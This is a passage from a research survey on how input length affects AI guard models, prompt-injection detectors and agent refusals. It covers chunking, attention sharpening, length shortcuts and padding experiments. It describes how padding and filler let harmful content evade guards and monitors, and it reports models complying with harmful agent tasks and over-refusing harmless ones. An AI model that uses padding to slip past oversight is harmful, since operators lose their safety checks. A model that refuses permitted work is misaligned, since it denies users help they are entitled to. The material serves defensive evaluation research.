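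Suppose again that each of 100 harmful tokens has ten times the weight of a filler token. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, raising it from 10 to 100. In a 32,768-token input, the harmful tokens' share of attention rises from 3% to 23%.

Sharpening gives more weight to the tokens that already score highest, so it helps only in heads that score harmful text above its surroundings. Chen and colleagues applied it to the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that did this most consistently across input lengths. Once those heads are chosen, an operator can use the method without knowing where the harmful text is. The operator does need access to the guard's internal calculations, so the method can't be used with guards available only through a company's online service.

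Sharpening recovered less performance than splitting did. At 32,768 words, the best sharpening setting raised the mean F1 score from 40.2 to 56.2. This fits the earlier experiment, in which strengthening a few heads' attention to the harmful passage improved recall by only a few points.

### Choosing the settings by length

The best chunk size and temperature varied with length, so Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each guard. Each table has 16 entries, one for each combination of eight lengths and two kinds of text (prompts and replies). Each entry holds the setting with the highest F1 score on 70% of LongGuard's passages, which may be to change nothing. The guard first classifies the whole input. If the result is "unsafe", it is final. Otherwise, the software looks up the setting for that length and kind of text, and the guard classifies the input again using that setting.

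The researchers tested the tables on the remaining passages and on four other sets of long texts. The table below shows each guard's average score across the five sets, using F1 for the three that include harmless texts and unsafe recall for the two that contain only attacks.

| Guard model | Original score | Gain from chunking | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
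| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Mean of six | 61.8 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking helped the guards that did worst on long inputs the most, and it barely helped the two that already did well. It improved PolyGuard's detection on LongGuard's own passages but lowered its score on both sets of long replies.

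One of the attack sets inflates the average gain from chunking. Its prompts contain many harmful demonstrations, so most chunks include one, and all six guards reached 100% with chunking. Without chunking, YuFeng-XGuard scored 10.6% on this set, mainly because 88% of its outputs were unreadable. When the set is excluded, YuFeng-XGuard's average gain falls from 22.7 points to 6.0.

An operator could skip the routing table and lose little of the benefit, at least on texts like these. A single chunking setting for all lengths raised the six-guard mean by 20.4 points, and the table and the rule that keeps an initial "unsafe" verdict together added only 1.4 more.

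### How false alarms add up

Every chunk is another chance for a mistake. Suppose that a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, and an operator splits a harmless document of 32,768 words into 256-word chunks. The guard gives 128 verdicts. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags the document is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^128 ≈ 12%

To bring that down to 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 12,700.

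Chen and colleagues measured much higher rates. With 256-word chunks, the six guards wrongly flagged 14.2% of safe inputs that fitted into one chunk, 20.8% of those with four chunks and 45.4% of those with 128. The single-chunk rate is high partly because some of LongGuard's safe passages come from XSTest and similar tests of over-refusal. But the longer inputs mostly added encyclopedia text that the researchers had already screened, so guards could wrongly flag ordinary documents more often.

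These errors were not independent. A constant 0.36% chance of error for each added chunk would account for the 45.4% rate at 128 chunks, but it would give only 15.1% at four chunks, where the measured rate was 20.8%. False alarms probably cluster in certain guards and certain texts. An operator who measured the rate on short documents and assumed a constant chance of error per chunk would overestimate the rate for long ones.

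False alarms also accumulate when a detector screens everything an assistant retrieves during a task. Zhuowen Liu ran prompt-injection detectors on harmless outputs from an assistant's tools, such as email search and calendars. One detector flagged 3.5% of the outputs, but 12.4% of the tasks contained at least one flagged output. The tasks had 3.5 outputs on average, so independent errors would produce a similar rate.

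Larger chunks mean fewer verdicts, but they again dilute the harmful passage. At 32,768 words, LongGuard's false-alarm rate was 75.5% with 64-word chunks and 34.9% with 512-word chunks. Detectors can also raise many false alarms when a document is left whole. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran nine prompt-injection detectors on long, unsplit synthetic documents, such as research papers and résumés. Two flagged every harmless document, and two others missed every planted instruction.

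Another option is to require more evidence than a single flag. In the kNNGuard audit, averaging the two highest scores gave an AUROC of 0.828 on long harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 0.815 for the highest score alone. The improvement is small, and a rule that requires two suspicious windows could miss harm that fits into one.

### Judging a text by reconstructing it

Chunking and sharpening both adapt guards that read a text from left to right and then predict a label. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the guard produces a label. Its LLaDA-Guard builds on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides.

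To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides a random 15% of its tokens and estimates how probable the hidden tokens are, given the rest of the prompt and a label. It does this three times with the label "safe" and three times with "unsafe", and uses the averages to estimate

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe" explains the text better, and the guard flags it. To judge a reply, the guard hides tokens only in the reply and leaves the user's prompt visible.

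This design could reduce dilution. The score adds up evidence from individual tokens, and harmless filler should contribute little because it should be about equally probable under either label. But the model still relies on attention to connect the label with the text, and the score uses only a sample of the tokens. For each label, three random selections of 15% leave about 61% of the tokens never hidden, which could make the score unreliable when the harmful passage is very short.

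Lek and colleagues placed the decisive harmful cue at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of filler. LLaDA-Guard's F1 score stayed close to its best wherever the cue was, but the scores of several left-to-right guards dropped sharply when the cue came early in a longer prompt.

The test compares each guard with its own best score, so it measures stability rather than accuracy. On six ordinary benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard was also as accurate as the strongest left-to-right guards, with a mean F1 score of 84.9 against 84.8 for WildGuard. It flagged 12% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3.

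It is less clear which part of the design makes the guard stable. The same trained model did worse on all five benchmarks tested when it predicted a label directly, which suggests that scoring by reconstruction helps. But those prompts had no added filler, and the ability to read in both directions may matter more for position. The researchers did not use LongGuard's benchmark, so their results are not directly comparable with LongGuard's results for chunking and sharpening.

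### Cost, missed harm and false alarms

LongGuard allows a direct comparison between reading a text whole, sharpening and chunking. The figures below are averages across six guards on its held-out passages, with routing tables used for both sharpening and chunking. Chen and colleagues published the false-alarm rates and the number of tokens processed for a 32,768-word input, relative to a single reading. The recall figures are estimates calculated from the average F1 scores and precision.

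| Method | Cost | Unsafe recall | False alarms | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read whole | 1.00 | about 54% | 16.9% | about 37 points |
| Sharpening | 1.76 | about 71% | 21.9% | about 49 points |
| Chunking | 2.94 | about 84% | 29.4% | about 54 points |

Chunking and sharpening both help the guards distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. The guards find considerably more harm with chunking than with sharpening, but they also raise more false alarms, which cancel more than half of that advantage in the harm gap.

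The effect of sharpening on false alarms also depends on the texts. On the two sets of long replies, sharpening reduced the false-alarm rate from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The routing rule never overturns an initial "unsafe" verdict, so the reduction probably came from unreadable outputs, which count as false alarms on safe texts, becoming readable "safe" labels.

Truncation would take less computation than any of these methods but would do badly on LongGuard, which places its passages at five positions. In a very long input, the first few hundred words would include the passage only about one time in five, so a guard that processed only those words would usually miss it. LLaDA-Guard takes among the most computation because it makes six passes over the text for each verdict, although they can run in parallel.

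The consequences of a flag matter as much as these rates. Out of 1,000 harmless inputs like LongGuard's, chunking would flag about 294 and a single reading about 169. If a flag blocks the user, the operator may find those 125 extra errors unacceptable. If it sends the document to a human reviewer, chunking helps by showing which few hundred words to check.

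## When classifiers learn length as a shortcut

The guards in the last two sections missed harmful passages mostly because harmless text surrounded them. A classifier can also respond to length itself. If the harmful texts in its training data tend to be longer than the harmless ones, treating long texts as harmful reduces its errors during training. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a classifier relies on a feature that happens to separate the training examples instead of the property its developers care about.

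A shortcut is hard to notice because it also works on the usual test. Developers normally set aside part of their data to test the classifier. The test texts come from the same sources as the training texts, so length is related to the labels in the same way in both.

### A rule that only counts words

Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts with these invented lengths.

| Length | Harmful | Harmless |
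|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 10 | 50 |
| 50 to 99 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 to 199 | 30 | 15 |
| 200 or more | 40 | 5 |

A rule that labels every text of 100 words or more "harmful" catches 70 of the 100 harmful texts and wrongly flags 20 of the 100 harmless ones. It classifies 150 of the 200 texts correctly, or 75%, using only the word count.

If we match the lengths by keeping equal numbers from both classes in each row (10, 20, 15 and 5), 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts remain. The rule flags 20 of each, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Outside the original dataset, the rule would flag every long harmless text and miss every short harmful one. Real classifiers also use the content of a text, so a length shortcut would mainly change their verdicts on borderline cases.

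An early remedy was cruder than this matching. Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*, trained classifiers to tell attack prompts from ordinary ones. In one of their datasets, the longest harmless prompt was 18 times as long as the longest attack. They made second versions of their datasets that kept only prompts within a length range common to both classes, and reported results for both versions. The filtering cut one dataset from 25,000 prompts per class to 15,791, and another to 5,358.

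Limiting both classes to the same length range removes the extremes, but their lengths can still differ within that range. In the first of these datasets, the longest prompts allowed were 12 times as long as the shortest. If someone kept only the invented texts of 50 to 199 words and then balanced the classes, the word-count rule would still be right 63% of the time.

### Length differences in safety datasets

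Harmful and harmless requests can differ in length even in carefully paired datasets. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmful requests in JailbreakBench average 86.0 characters and their harmless counterparts 73.8. Length alone separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.654, so a random harmful request is longer than a random harmless one about 65% of the time.

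WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and jailbreak-style prompts, has the opposite imbalance. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 142 tokens for 2,000 of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreak-style prompts and 191 for 210 harmless ones in the same style. It also lists 400 HarmBench requests, which average 18 tokens and never exceed 39. In a dataset that combined those requests with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, every text longer than 39 tokens would be harmless.

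WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts written in jailbreak style to prevent a similar shortcut. A model that sees this style only in harmful training examples may start to refuse harmless requests too (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024).

The share of unsafe examples in a guard model's training data can also differ by format. *AprielGuard* lists about 160,000 conversations, of which 29% are unsafe, and about 168,000 single prompts, of which 51% are unsafe. Conversations are usually longer than single prompts, so the long texts in this set are probably safe more often than the short ones. But the cue is weak, because labelling every conversation safe and every single prompt unsafe would be right 61% of the time, compared with 60% for labelling everything safe. Attack style is a stronger cue, since 77% of the examples marked as adversarial are unsafe, compared with 25% of the others.

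If a guard learned that long texts are usually safe, it would detect less harm in long inputs even when the same share of the text was harmful. This is another possible reason recall fell on LongGuard's repeated passages. AprielGuard did well on its developers' long test texts, so an imbalance in format does not always lead to poor detection.

Length is only one of the features that can reveal which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this wider problem with probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. The training data came from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts, but several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts. A probe can label a text from one of those datasets correctly just by identifying its source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

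A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test texts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Datasets that contained both classes also showed a gap, so datasets with only one class are not the whole cause. These figures combine the effects of every cue that distinguishes one dataset from another, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from length.

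### Testing for an effect of length

Zhang, Feng and colleagues studied whether two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, internally represent the harm in requests written in 19 disguised forms. They trained a probe on the guards' activations for plain requests and applied it to the disguised ones. They also developed two ways to check whether length could explain the result.

Researchers often use a permutation test to see whether a probe does better than chance. They shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and check how often the probe scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. But shuffling also breaks the link between label and length. A probe that responds only to length will therefore do better on the real labels and pass the test.

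Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the requests into ten groups by length and shuffled labels only within each group. In this length-matched null, long requests keep the same proportion of harmful labels after every shuffle, so a probe gains nothing from length. For Llama Guard 3, the probe passed on 17 of the 19 forms with the ordinary test and on 6 with the length-matched null. For WildGuard, the count fell from 12 to 7.

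A stricter test always rejects more results, so the researchers also needed evidence that it rejected the right ones. They asked the general models that the guards are built on to decode the disguised requests. One model could decode only 7 of the 19 forms at all, and the other only 5. If the guards have the same limits, at least 10 of the 17 passes and 7 of the 12 were false. The length-matched null reduced these false passes to 1 and 3.

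Block rates need a different check because they are not probe scores. For a guard that blocks k texts from a mixed set of harmful and harmless ones, the researchers calculated the largest harm gap that a rule could produce by blocking either the k longest texts or the k shortest. In the invented dataset above, a guard that blocks 90 of the 200 texts could reach a gap of 70 − 20 = 50 points from length alone.

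They applied this bound to six combinations of guard and written form. The measured harm gaps were 36 to 54 points, and the bounds were 21 to 34 points. Every gap exceeded its bound, by 10 to 32 points, so length could not fully explain any of them, though it could still contribute.

The bound depends on the unit of length. In one case, it was 22 points with length measured in characters and 34 with length measured in the guard's own tokens, while the measured gap was 44. The method also covers only rules that treat longer texts as consistently more suspicious or consistently less so. A rule that could flag any set of lengths could separate 200 texts almost perfectly by chance.

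JailbreakBench's length difference seems to affect probes much more than refusals. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues matched the harmful and harmless requests on length, and the assistants' harm gaps changed by at most 2.4 points.

### Prompt-injection detectors that follow the conversation

Length and position can make a detector of planted instructions look nearly perfect. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes on six models working as agents, using tools such as email and banking software. Just before an agent acts, the probes check its activations for signs that it has read instructions planted by an attacker.

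Researchers usually test such probes on tasks that contain an attack. The positive examples are the moments right after the agent reads the planted text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same tasks. In AgentDojo, the simulated environment used for these tests, planted text appears at predictable points and usually makes a tool's output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers and gave it no access to the text or the activations. Four described the position in the conversation, and three gave the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications included in its training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of the real probes. With only the four position numbers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

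The researchers then compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the planted text. The twin matches the attack in position but is shorter. The AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The researchers also made look-alikes of similar length by replacing the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. On these, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.65.

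The real probes partly detected the planted request, since they ranked most attacks above their clean twins. But at the default threshold they also flagged most of the harmless texts. The table compares these probes with ones that had twins and look-alikes in their training data. Each figure is the median percentage of texts flagged across the six models.

| What the agent had just read | Known applications, standard training | Known applications, matched training | New applications, standard training | New applications, matched training |
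|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack without special formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Most of the improvement came from the training data. The matched probes also used a different training method, but probes trained with that method on the standard data still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes in known applications. Adding clean moments from the same positions as the attacks helped much more than adding the same number from other positions. In new applications, the matched probes missed many unformatted attacks at this threshold, so false alarms fell partly because the probes' scores were lower overall.

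Kale and Vishwanath note that these cues come from the way AgentDojo is built and may not appear in real traffic. A detector that depends on them could therefore do worse in use than in testing.

### When length raises suspicion

LongGuard's guards mostly became more likely to call a text safe as it grew, but some detectors of web attacks do the opposite. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested systems that screen web requests, the messages a browser sends to a website, and pass suspicious ones on for closer examination. Web requests are not chat prompts, so the rates do not carry over to chat assistants or their guards.

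The researchers tested six systems. Clef and Jev are commercial models that answer typed questions with a probability. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained on web attacks. The other three are a classifier that counts short character sequences, a public set of hand-written rules, and an anomaly detector that models the usual length and characters of each parameter. The researchers set each system to pass on about 5% of ordinary harmless requests, then added about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to each of 300 harmless requests and 704 attacks.

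| System | Harmless requests passed on, before and after padding | Attacks passed on, before and after padding | Harm gap, before and after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 4% → 97% | 98% → 100% | 94 → 3 points |
| ModernBERT | 5% → 50% | 93% → 43% | 88 → −7 points |
| Jev | 5% → 43% | 99% → 99% | 94 → 56 points |
| Character sequences | 5% → 0% | 58% → 15% | 53 → 15 points |
| Hand-written rules | 4% → 3% | 95% → 95% | 91 → 92 points |
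| Anomaly detector | 3% → 100% | 53% → 100% | 50 → 0 points |

Padding caused errors even in some simple systems. The character-sequence classifier and the rules flagged fewer than 5% of harmless requests, but the anomaly detector, which models length directly, flagged every padded request. The character-sequence classifier also missed most of the padded attacks, so the rules were the only system in the table whose flagging rates for harmless requests and attacks both stayed nearly unchanged.

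ModernBERT may have learned to use length as a shortcut, because Kisielewicz and colleagues limited its harmless training requests to 1,000 characters but did not limit the attacks. Truncation probably matters too, because ModernBERT reads at most 512 tokens and the padding came before the attack. In many padded requests it probably never reached the attack, which would explain why it passed on attacks and harmless requests at similar rates.

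Clef and Jev had no training on this dataset, so they cannot have learned a shortcut from its length limit. They may have reacted more to the padding's meaningless content than to its length. None of the researchers' other edits added ordinary text of the same length, which would have helped separate the effects of content and length. The thresholds also came from harmless requests of at most 1,000 characters, so they may have been too low for longer ones.

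An operator cannot avoid the problem by rejecting long requests, because some are legitimate. About 7% of the distinct requests recorded from ordinary browsing were longer than the shortest padded one. But accepting all long requests leaves the second stage open to flooding. If Clef does the screening and the second stage can examine ten requests a second, it would take about 200 ordinary harmless requests a second to fill that stage, but only about 10 padded ones.

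### The harmless comparison arm

Clef's results show why a block rate on attacks should be compared with the block rate on harmless texts. Clef blocked 100% of padded attacks, but it also blocked 97% of padded harmless requests, so the first figure alone would wrongly suggest perfect detection. The same problem arose in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* with the assistant that refused 99% of disguised requests, whether harmful or harmless.

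A study of length therefore needs four groups: harmful and harmless requests, each in a short and a long version. The effect on the ability to tell them apart is the change in the harm gap:

change = (long harmful − long harmless) − (short harmful − short harmless)

Each term is a refusal or block rate. If the long harmful requests have a template or other framing around them, the long harmless ones need the same framing. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether a model is responding to the harm or to the framing. Zhang and colleagues found that one assistant refused 10% of harmless requests in plain form and 83% of the same requests placed unaltered inside an attack template.

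Kisielewicz and colleagues found a similar problem with the form of web requests. After they retrained ModernBERT with older attacks on known software flaws, it flagged 99% of attacks from 2025 and 2026. They also replaced the attack in 62 of the recent requests with a legitimate value, such as a search term, and ModernBERT flagged 89% of these harmless versions. A control classifier that received no parameter values, and therefore none of the attacks inside them, flagged 93% of the recent attacks and all of the harmless versions. Both classifiers would have appeared successful in a test that used only attacks.

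The topic of the harmless texts matters too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that separated harmful prompts from everyday requests better than from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. According to the paper, this is likely because many of these harmless prompts touch on sensitive subjects and resemble harmful ones. A detector could therefore look better when tested against short everyday questions, because they differ from harmful prompts in both length and topic.

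### Controls for a claim about length

A study that attributes a change in verdicts to length has to rule out the other things that changed with it. The studies above suggest these controls:

1. Report the lengths of the harmful and harmless texts separately, in characters and in the tested model's own tokens.
2. Score a rule that uses only length. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) did this for a measure that detects, from a model's parameters, whether its training included harmful answers. Average answer length alone distinguished models trained on 5% harmful examples from those trained on none with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, whereas the measure itself reached at least 0.98.
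3. Compare harmful and harmless texts within narrow length bands, and repeat the analysis with different bands. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used 5, 10 and 20 groups.
4. Give the harmless texts the same length, form and topic as the harmful ones, and report the change in the harm gap.
5. Vary length separately from what the added text contains. At each length, this means testing ordinary text as well as meaningless characters, and including inputs in which the harmful share stays constant.
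6. Test a trained classifier on a dataset from a source that was not in its training data.
7. Run the unchanged requests again. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeated runs moved the harm gap by 1 to 6 points even though the assistants always chose their most probable next token, so a length effect of that size could be noise.

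## What harmless padding does to refusals

Chen and colleagues traced most of the harm that guard models miss in long texts to harmful content making up a smaller share of the text. An assistant can go wrong in more ways than a guard model, because it may refuse a padded request, carry it out, misunderstand it or lose track of it. Padding can therefore raise or lower an assistant's refusal rate without making it more careful or more willing to help with harm.

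### Agents with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured both effects in agents with tools such as web search or a social media account. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools, so the agents could not post or send anything real. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, with four versions of each task. The researchers chose the easiest version, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call. The models could do such tasks without padding, so when they failed with padding, the padding was probably the cause.

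A language model judged whether the agent had refused. Separately, hand-written checks scored from 0 to 1 how much of the task the agent completed, using criteria such as whether it called the right tools in the right order. On harmful tasks, this is the harm score. The researchers scored harmless tasks the same way.

They tried four kinds of padding:

- random tokens, which form no readable text
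- unrelated prose, taken from fiction in five genres
- related prose, mostly Wikipedia articles about the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, which the prompt told the agent to ignore

Some of those other tasks were harmful, so the fourth kind of padding was not strictly harmless. Padding made of example dialogues is a different case, because a model may copy the pattern. The padding came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds later. It ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, except in one GPT-4.1-nano run, which used 800,000.

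The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Stated context length | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | about 5% → about 40% | 80% → 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | about 80% → 10% or 40% | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dip slightly, then jump near the limit | falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | very high throughout | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

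The paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, but its results section describes a fall to half the starting rate, or about 40%. The paper also lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1 but describes a run with 200,000, so the true length of that run is unclear.

GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most padding it could handle. It often refused by offering a harmless alternative, and the judge used for the other models failed to recognize many of these replies as refusals. The researchers therefore used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5, so its refusal rate is hard to compare with the others.

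GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from 5% to 40%, or from about two of the 44 tasks to about 18. That increase is too large to be noise, especially since each result averages at least three runs. The reported differences between categories of harm are less certain, because each category has only five or six tasks. The models also ran on online services, whose own filters may have caused some of the refusals.

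### When a lost task looks like a change in caution

Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it is unlikely to complete harmful tasks at that length either, whatever its refusal rate. This is the capability confound. Padding changes both a model's ability to do a task and its willingness to do it, and the refusal rate does not separate these effects.

Suppose that padding makes a model lose the task in a fraction L of its runs. The model refuses a fraction r of the harmful tasks it still understands, and the judge counts a fraction q of the lost runs as refusals. Then

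refusal rate = (1 − L) × r + L × q

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the harmful tasks it understands. If it loses half of all tasks and the judge counts none of the lost runs as refusals, its refusal rate falls to 40%. If a second model refuses only 5% of the harmful tasks it understands and also loses half of all tasks, but the judge counts three-quarters of the lost runs as refusals, its rate rises to 40%. These hypothetical cases reproduce the rise for GPT-4.1-nano and the smaller of the two falls for Grok 4 Fast, although neither hypothetical model's willingness to do harm has changed. As L, the share of tasks lost, approaches 1, the refusal rate depends only on what a confused model tends to write and how the judge classifies it.

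Models also decline more often in long contexts for reasons unrelated to harm. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of questions with a false premise when the context was 2,000 tokens long, and 89.6% when it was 128,000. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals in their own results.

Failing without refusing is common too. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that a system called DrugAgent successfully answered 1.3% of harmful requests but explicitly refused only 8.7%. About 90% of its replies did neither, at least according to a detector that looks for refusal phrases.

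#### What the harmless tasks reveal

The scores on harmless tasks help estimate how much of a change comes from lost ability. GPT-4.1-nano's harmless score halved at 200,000 tokens, while its harm score fell to about a third. If the padding had only made the model less able, the harm score should also have halved.

The extra refusals can explain the difference. The share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. Together with the halved ability, this would reduce the harm score to 0.5 × 60/95, or about 32%, of its original level, which is close to the measured level. At least some of the new refusals were therefore probably specific to harmful tasks. The estimate is rough because it assumes that refused runs earned no points and that the model did not refuse harmless tasks.

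GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, but it performed even worse, and its scores on harmful and harmless tasks were similar. A reader who saw only the refusal rate might conclude that the model had become more dangerous.

For Grok 4 Fast, the informative range is 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, where refusals were already falling but the model could still do harmless tasks. Its harm score in that range stayed near the unpadded level. Refusals fell more at 200,000 tokens, but the model's ability had already collapsed by then, so fewer refusals did not lead to completed harmful tasks.

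DeepSeek-V3.1, the steadiest of the four, shows the clearest hint of a real loss of caution. Up to 50,000 tokens, its harm score rose while its refusals fell slightly. Lost ability cannot explain a rising harm score. The change was small, though, and reversed near the model's maximum length.

### Refusals that come after the work has begun

Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal immediate if the agent refuses as soon as it reads the task, and delayed if it first calls one or more tools. Delayed refusals made up only a small percentage of all refusals, but their share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

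A delayed refusal is useful evidence about the capability confound. An agent that makes sensible progress on a task and then declines the harmful step has evidently kept track of the task. An immediate refusal is more ambiguous, because a confused model might also refuse immediately.

Delayed refusals are also less safe. By the time the agent stops, it may have gathered information or taken an action that it cannot undo. AgentHarm gives partial credit for completed steps, so a run can count as a refusal and still add to the harm score. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the tools may explain why the refusals come late, since a search looks innocent on its own and a post to social media may not. They recommend that operators monitor an agent's intermediate actions, because checking only the request or the final answer could miss the damage.

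The researchers interpret the growing proportion of delayed refusals as a sign that long contexts make models less likely to recognize harm early. That may be right, but Grok 4 Fast's total refusals were falling at the same time, and the proportion would also rise if immediate refusals disappeared while the number of delayed ones stayed the same.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This finding is about ordinary conversations, not padded tasks.

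### Documents that the request refers to

People attach documents to requests much more often than they add 100,000 random tokens. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,543 requests with attached text, which averages 5,424 words. Crowd workers searched the web for documents on topics such as fraud and self-harm, then wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe answer from a model using the document. The instructions cover six kinds of task, including summarizing, rewriting and answering questions.

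The researchers tested 16 models with the instruction alone and then with the document added. In the long version, they placed the instruction before the document in one run and after it in another, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. Every model was less safe in the long version, and only two Claude models gave safe replies in more than 53% of the long cases.

The scoring rule exaggerates the fall in safety rates because a long case has two chances to fail and a short one has one. If a model's two replies were independent and the document had no effect, its safety rate would still drop from p to p². The last column of the table shows p² for six of the models.

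| Model | Instruction alone (% safe) | With document (% safe) | Expected from the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 |

Two replies to the same instruction probably agree more often than independent replies would, so the rule's true effect should be smaller than this estimate. It could still explain much of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral 7B, but it cannot explain most of the fall for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B.

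Lost ability can't explain these falls either. A confused reply that contains nothing harmful should count as safe, so a model that lost track of its instruction would look safer in this test. The judge, a system of three GPT-4o mini agents, was right on 92% of a 500-sample test set, so its errors are too few to account for the largest falls.

#### Relevance and length in LongSafety

Lu and colleagues tested which property of the documents mattered by replacing the document in 400 cases with random words or a document from a different category of harm, keeping the length the same. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant document. Random words and mismatched documents had similar effects. For the two Llama models, the choice of text made only a small difference.

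A relevant document can distract a model, but it may also contain the material that the instruction asks for. The model then needs only to copy or summarize it to give a harmful answer, so such a document is not strictly padding. The mismatched documents were not neutral either, since they also came from searches on harmful topics.

In a second experiment, the researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and shortened each document to between 100 and 4,000 words, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little after that. Since those 500 words were the most relevant, the researchers concluded that relevance affected the GPT models more than length did. The experiment cannot fully separate length from relevance for the Llama models,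 because each longer version also added new content on the topic.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes a cleaner test of length, in which harmful text supplied for a harmless task was made longer with almost no change in meaning. The rate of harmful replies fell only slightly for Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and a manual check found that these models were confused by the repetition, not refusing. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose considerably when the text approached the maximum input length. Both studies found a stronger effect of length in Llama models than in GPT models, though with different kinds of harmful content.

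### Pad tokens that the model should ignore

In engineering, "padding" has a narrower meaning. Software that runs several prompts through a model at once usually needs them to be the same length, so it fills out the shorter ones with meaningless pad tokens. It should also mask these tokens so that the model ignores them, but programming errors sometimes leave them unmasked.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) simulated this error by putting up to 128 unmasked pad tokens before prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Without pad tokens, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests. The rate fell to 3.5% with 8 pad tokens, then rose to 22.5% with 64 and 77.5% with 128. The dip was only nine requests and could be partly chance, but the rise is too large to be chance.

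There is no reason to expect a paragraph of ordinary prose to have the same effect as a similar number of unmasked pad tokens. Models normally train with pad tokens masked, so they haven't learned to handle a long run of visible ones. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, even random tokens changed refusals little until there were several thousand of them. An operator can fix the pad-token error completely by masking the tokens, but can't do the same with text a user adds, because the assistant has to read it.
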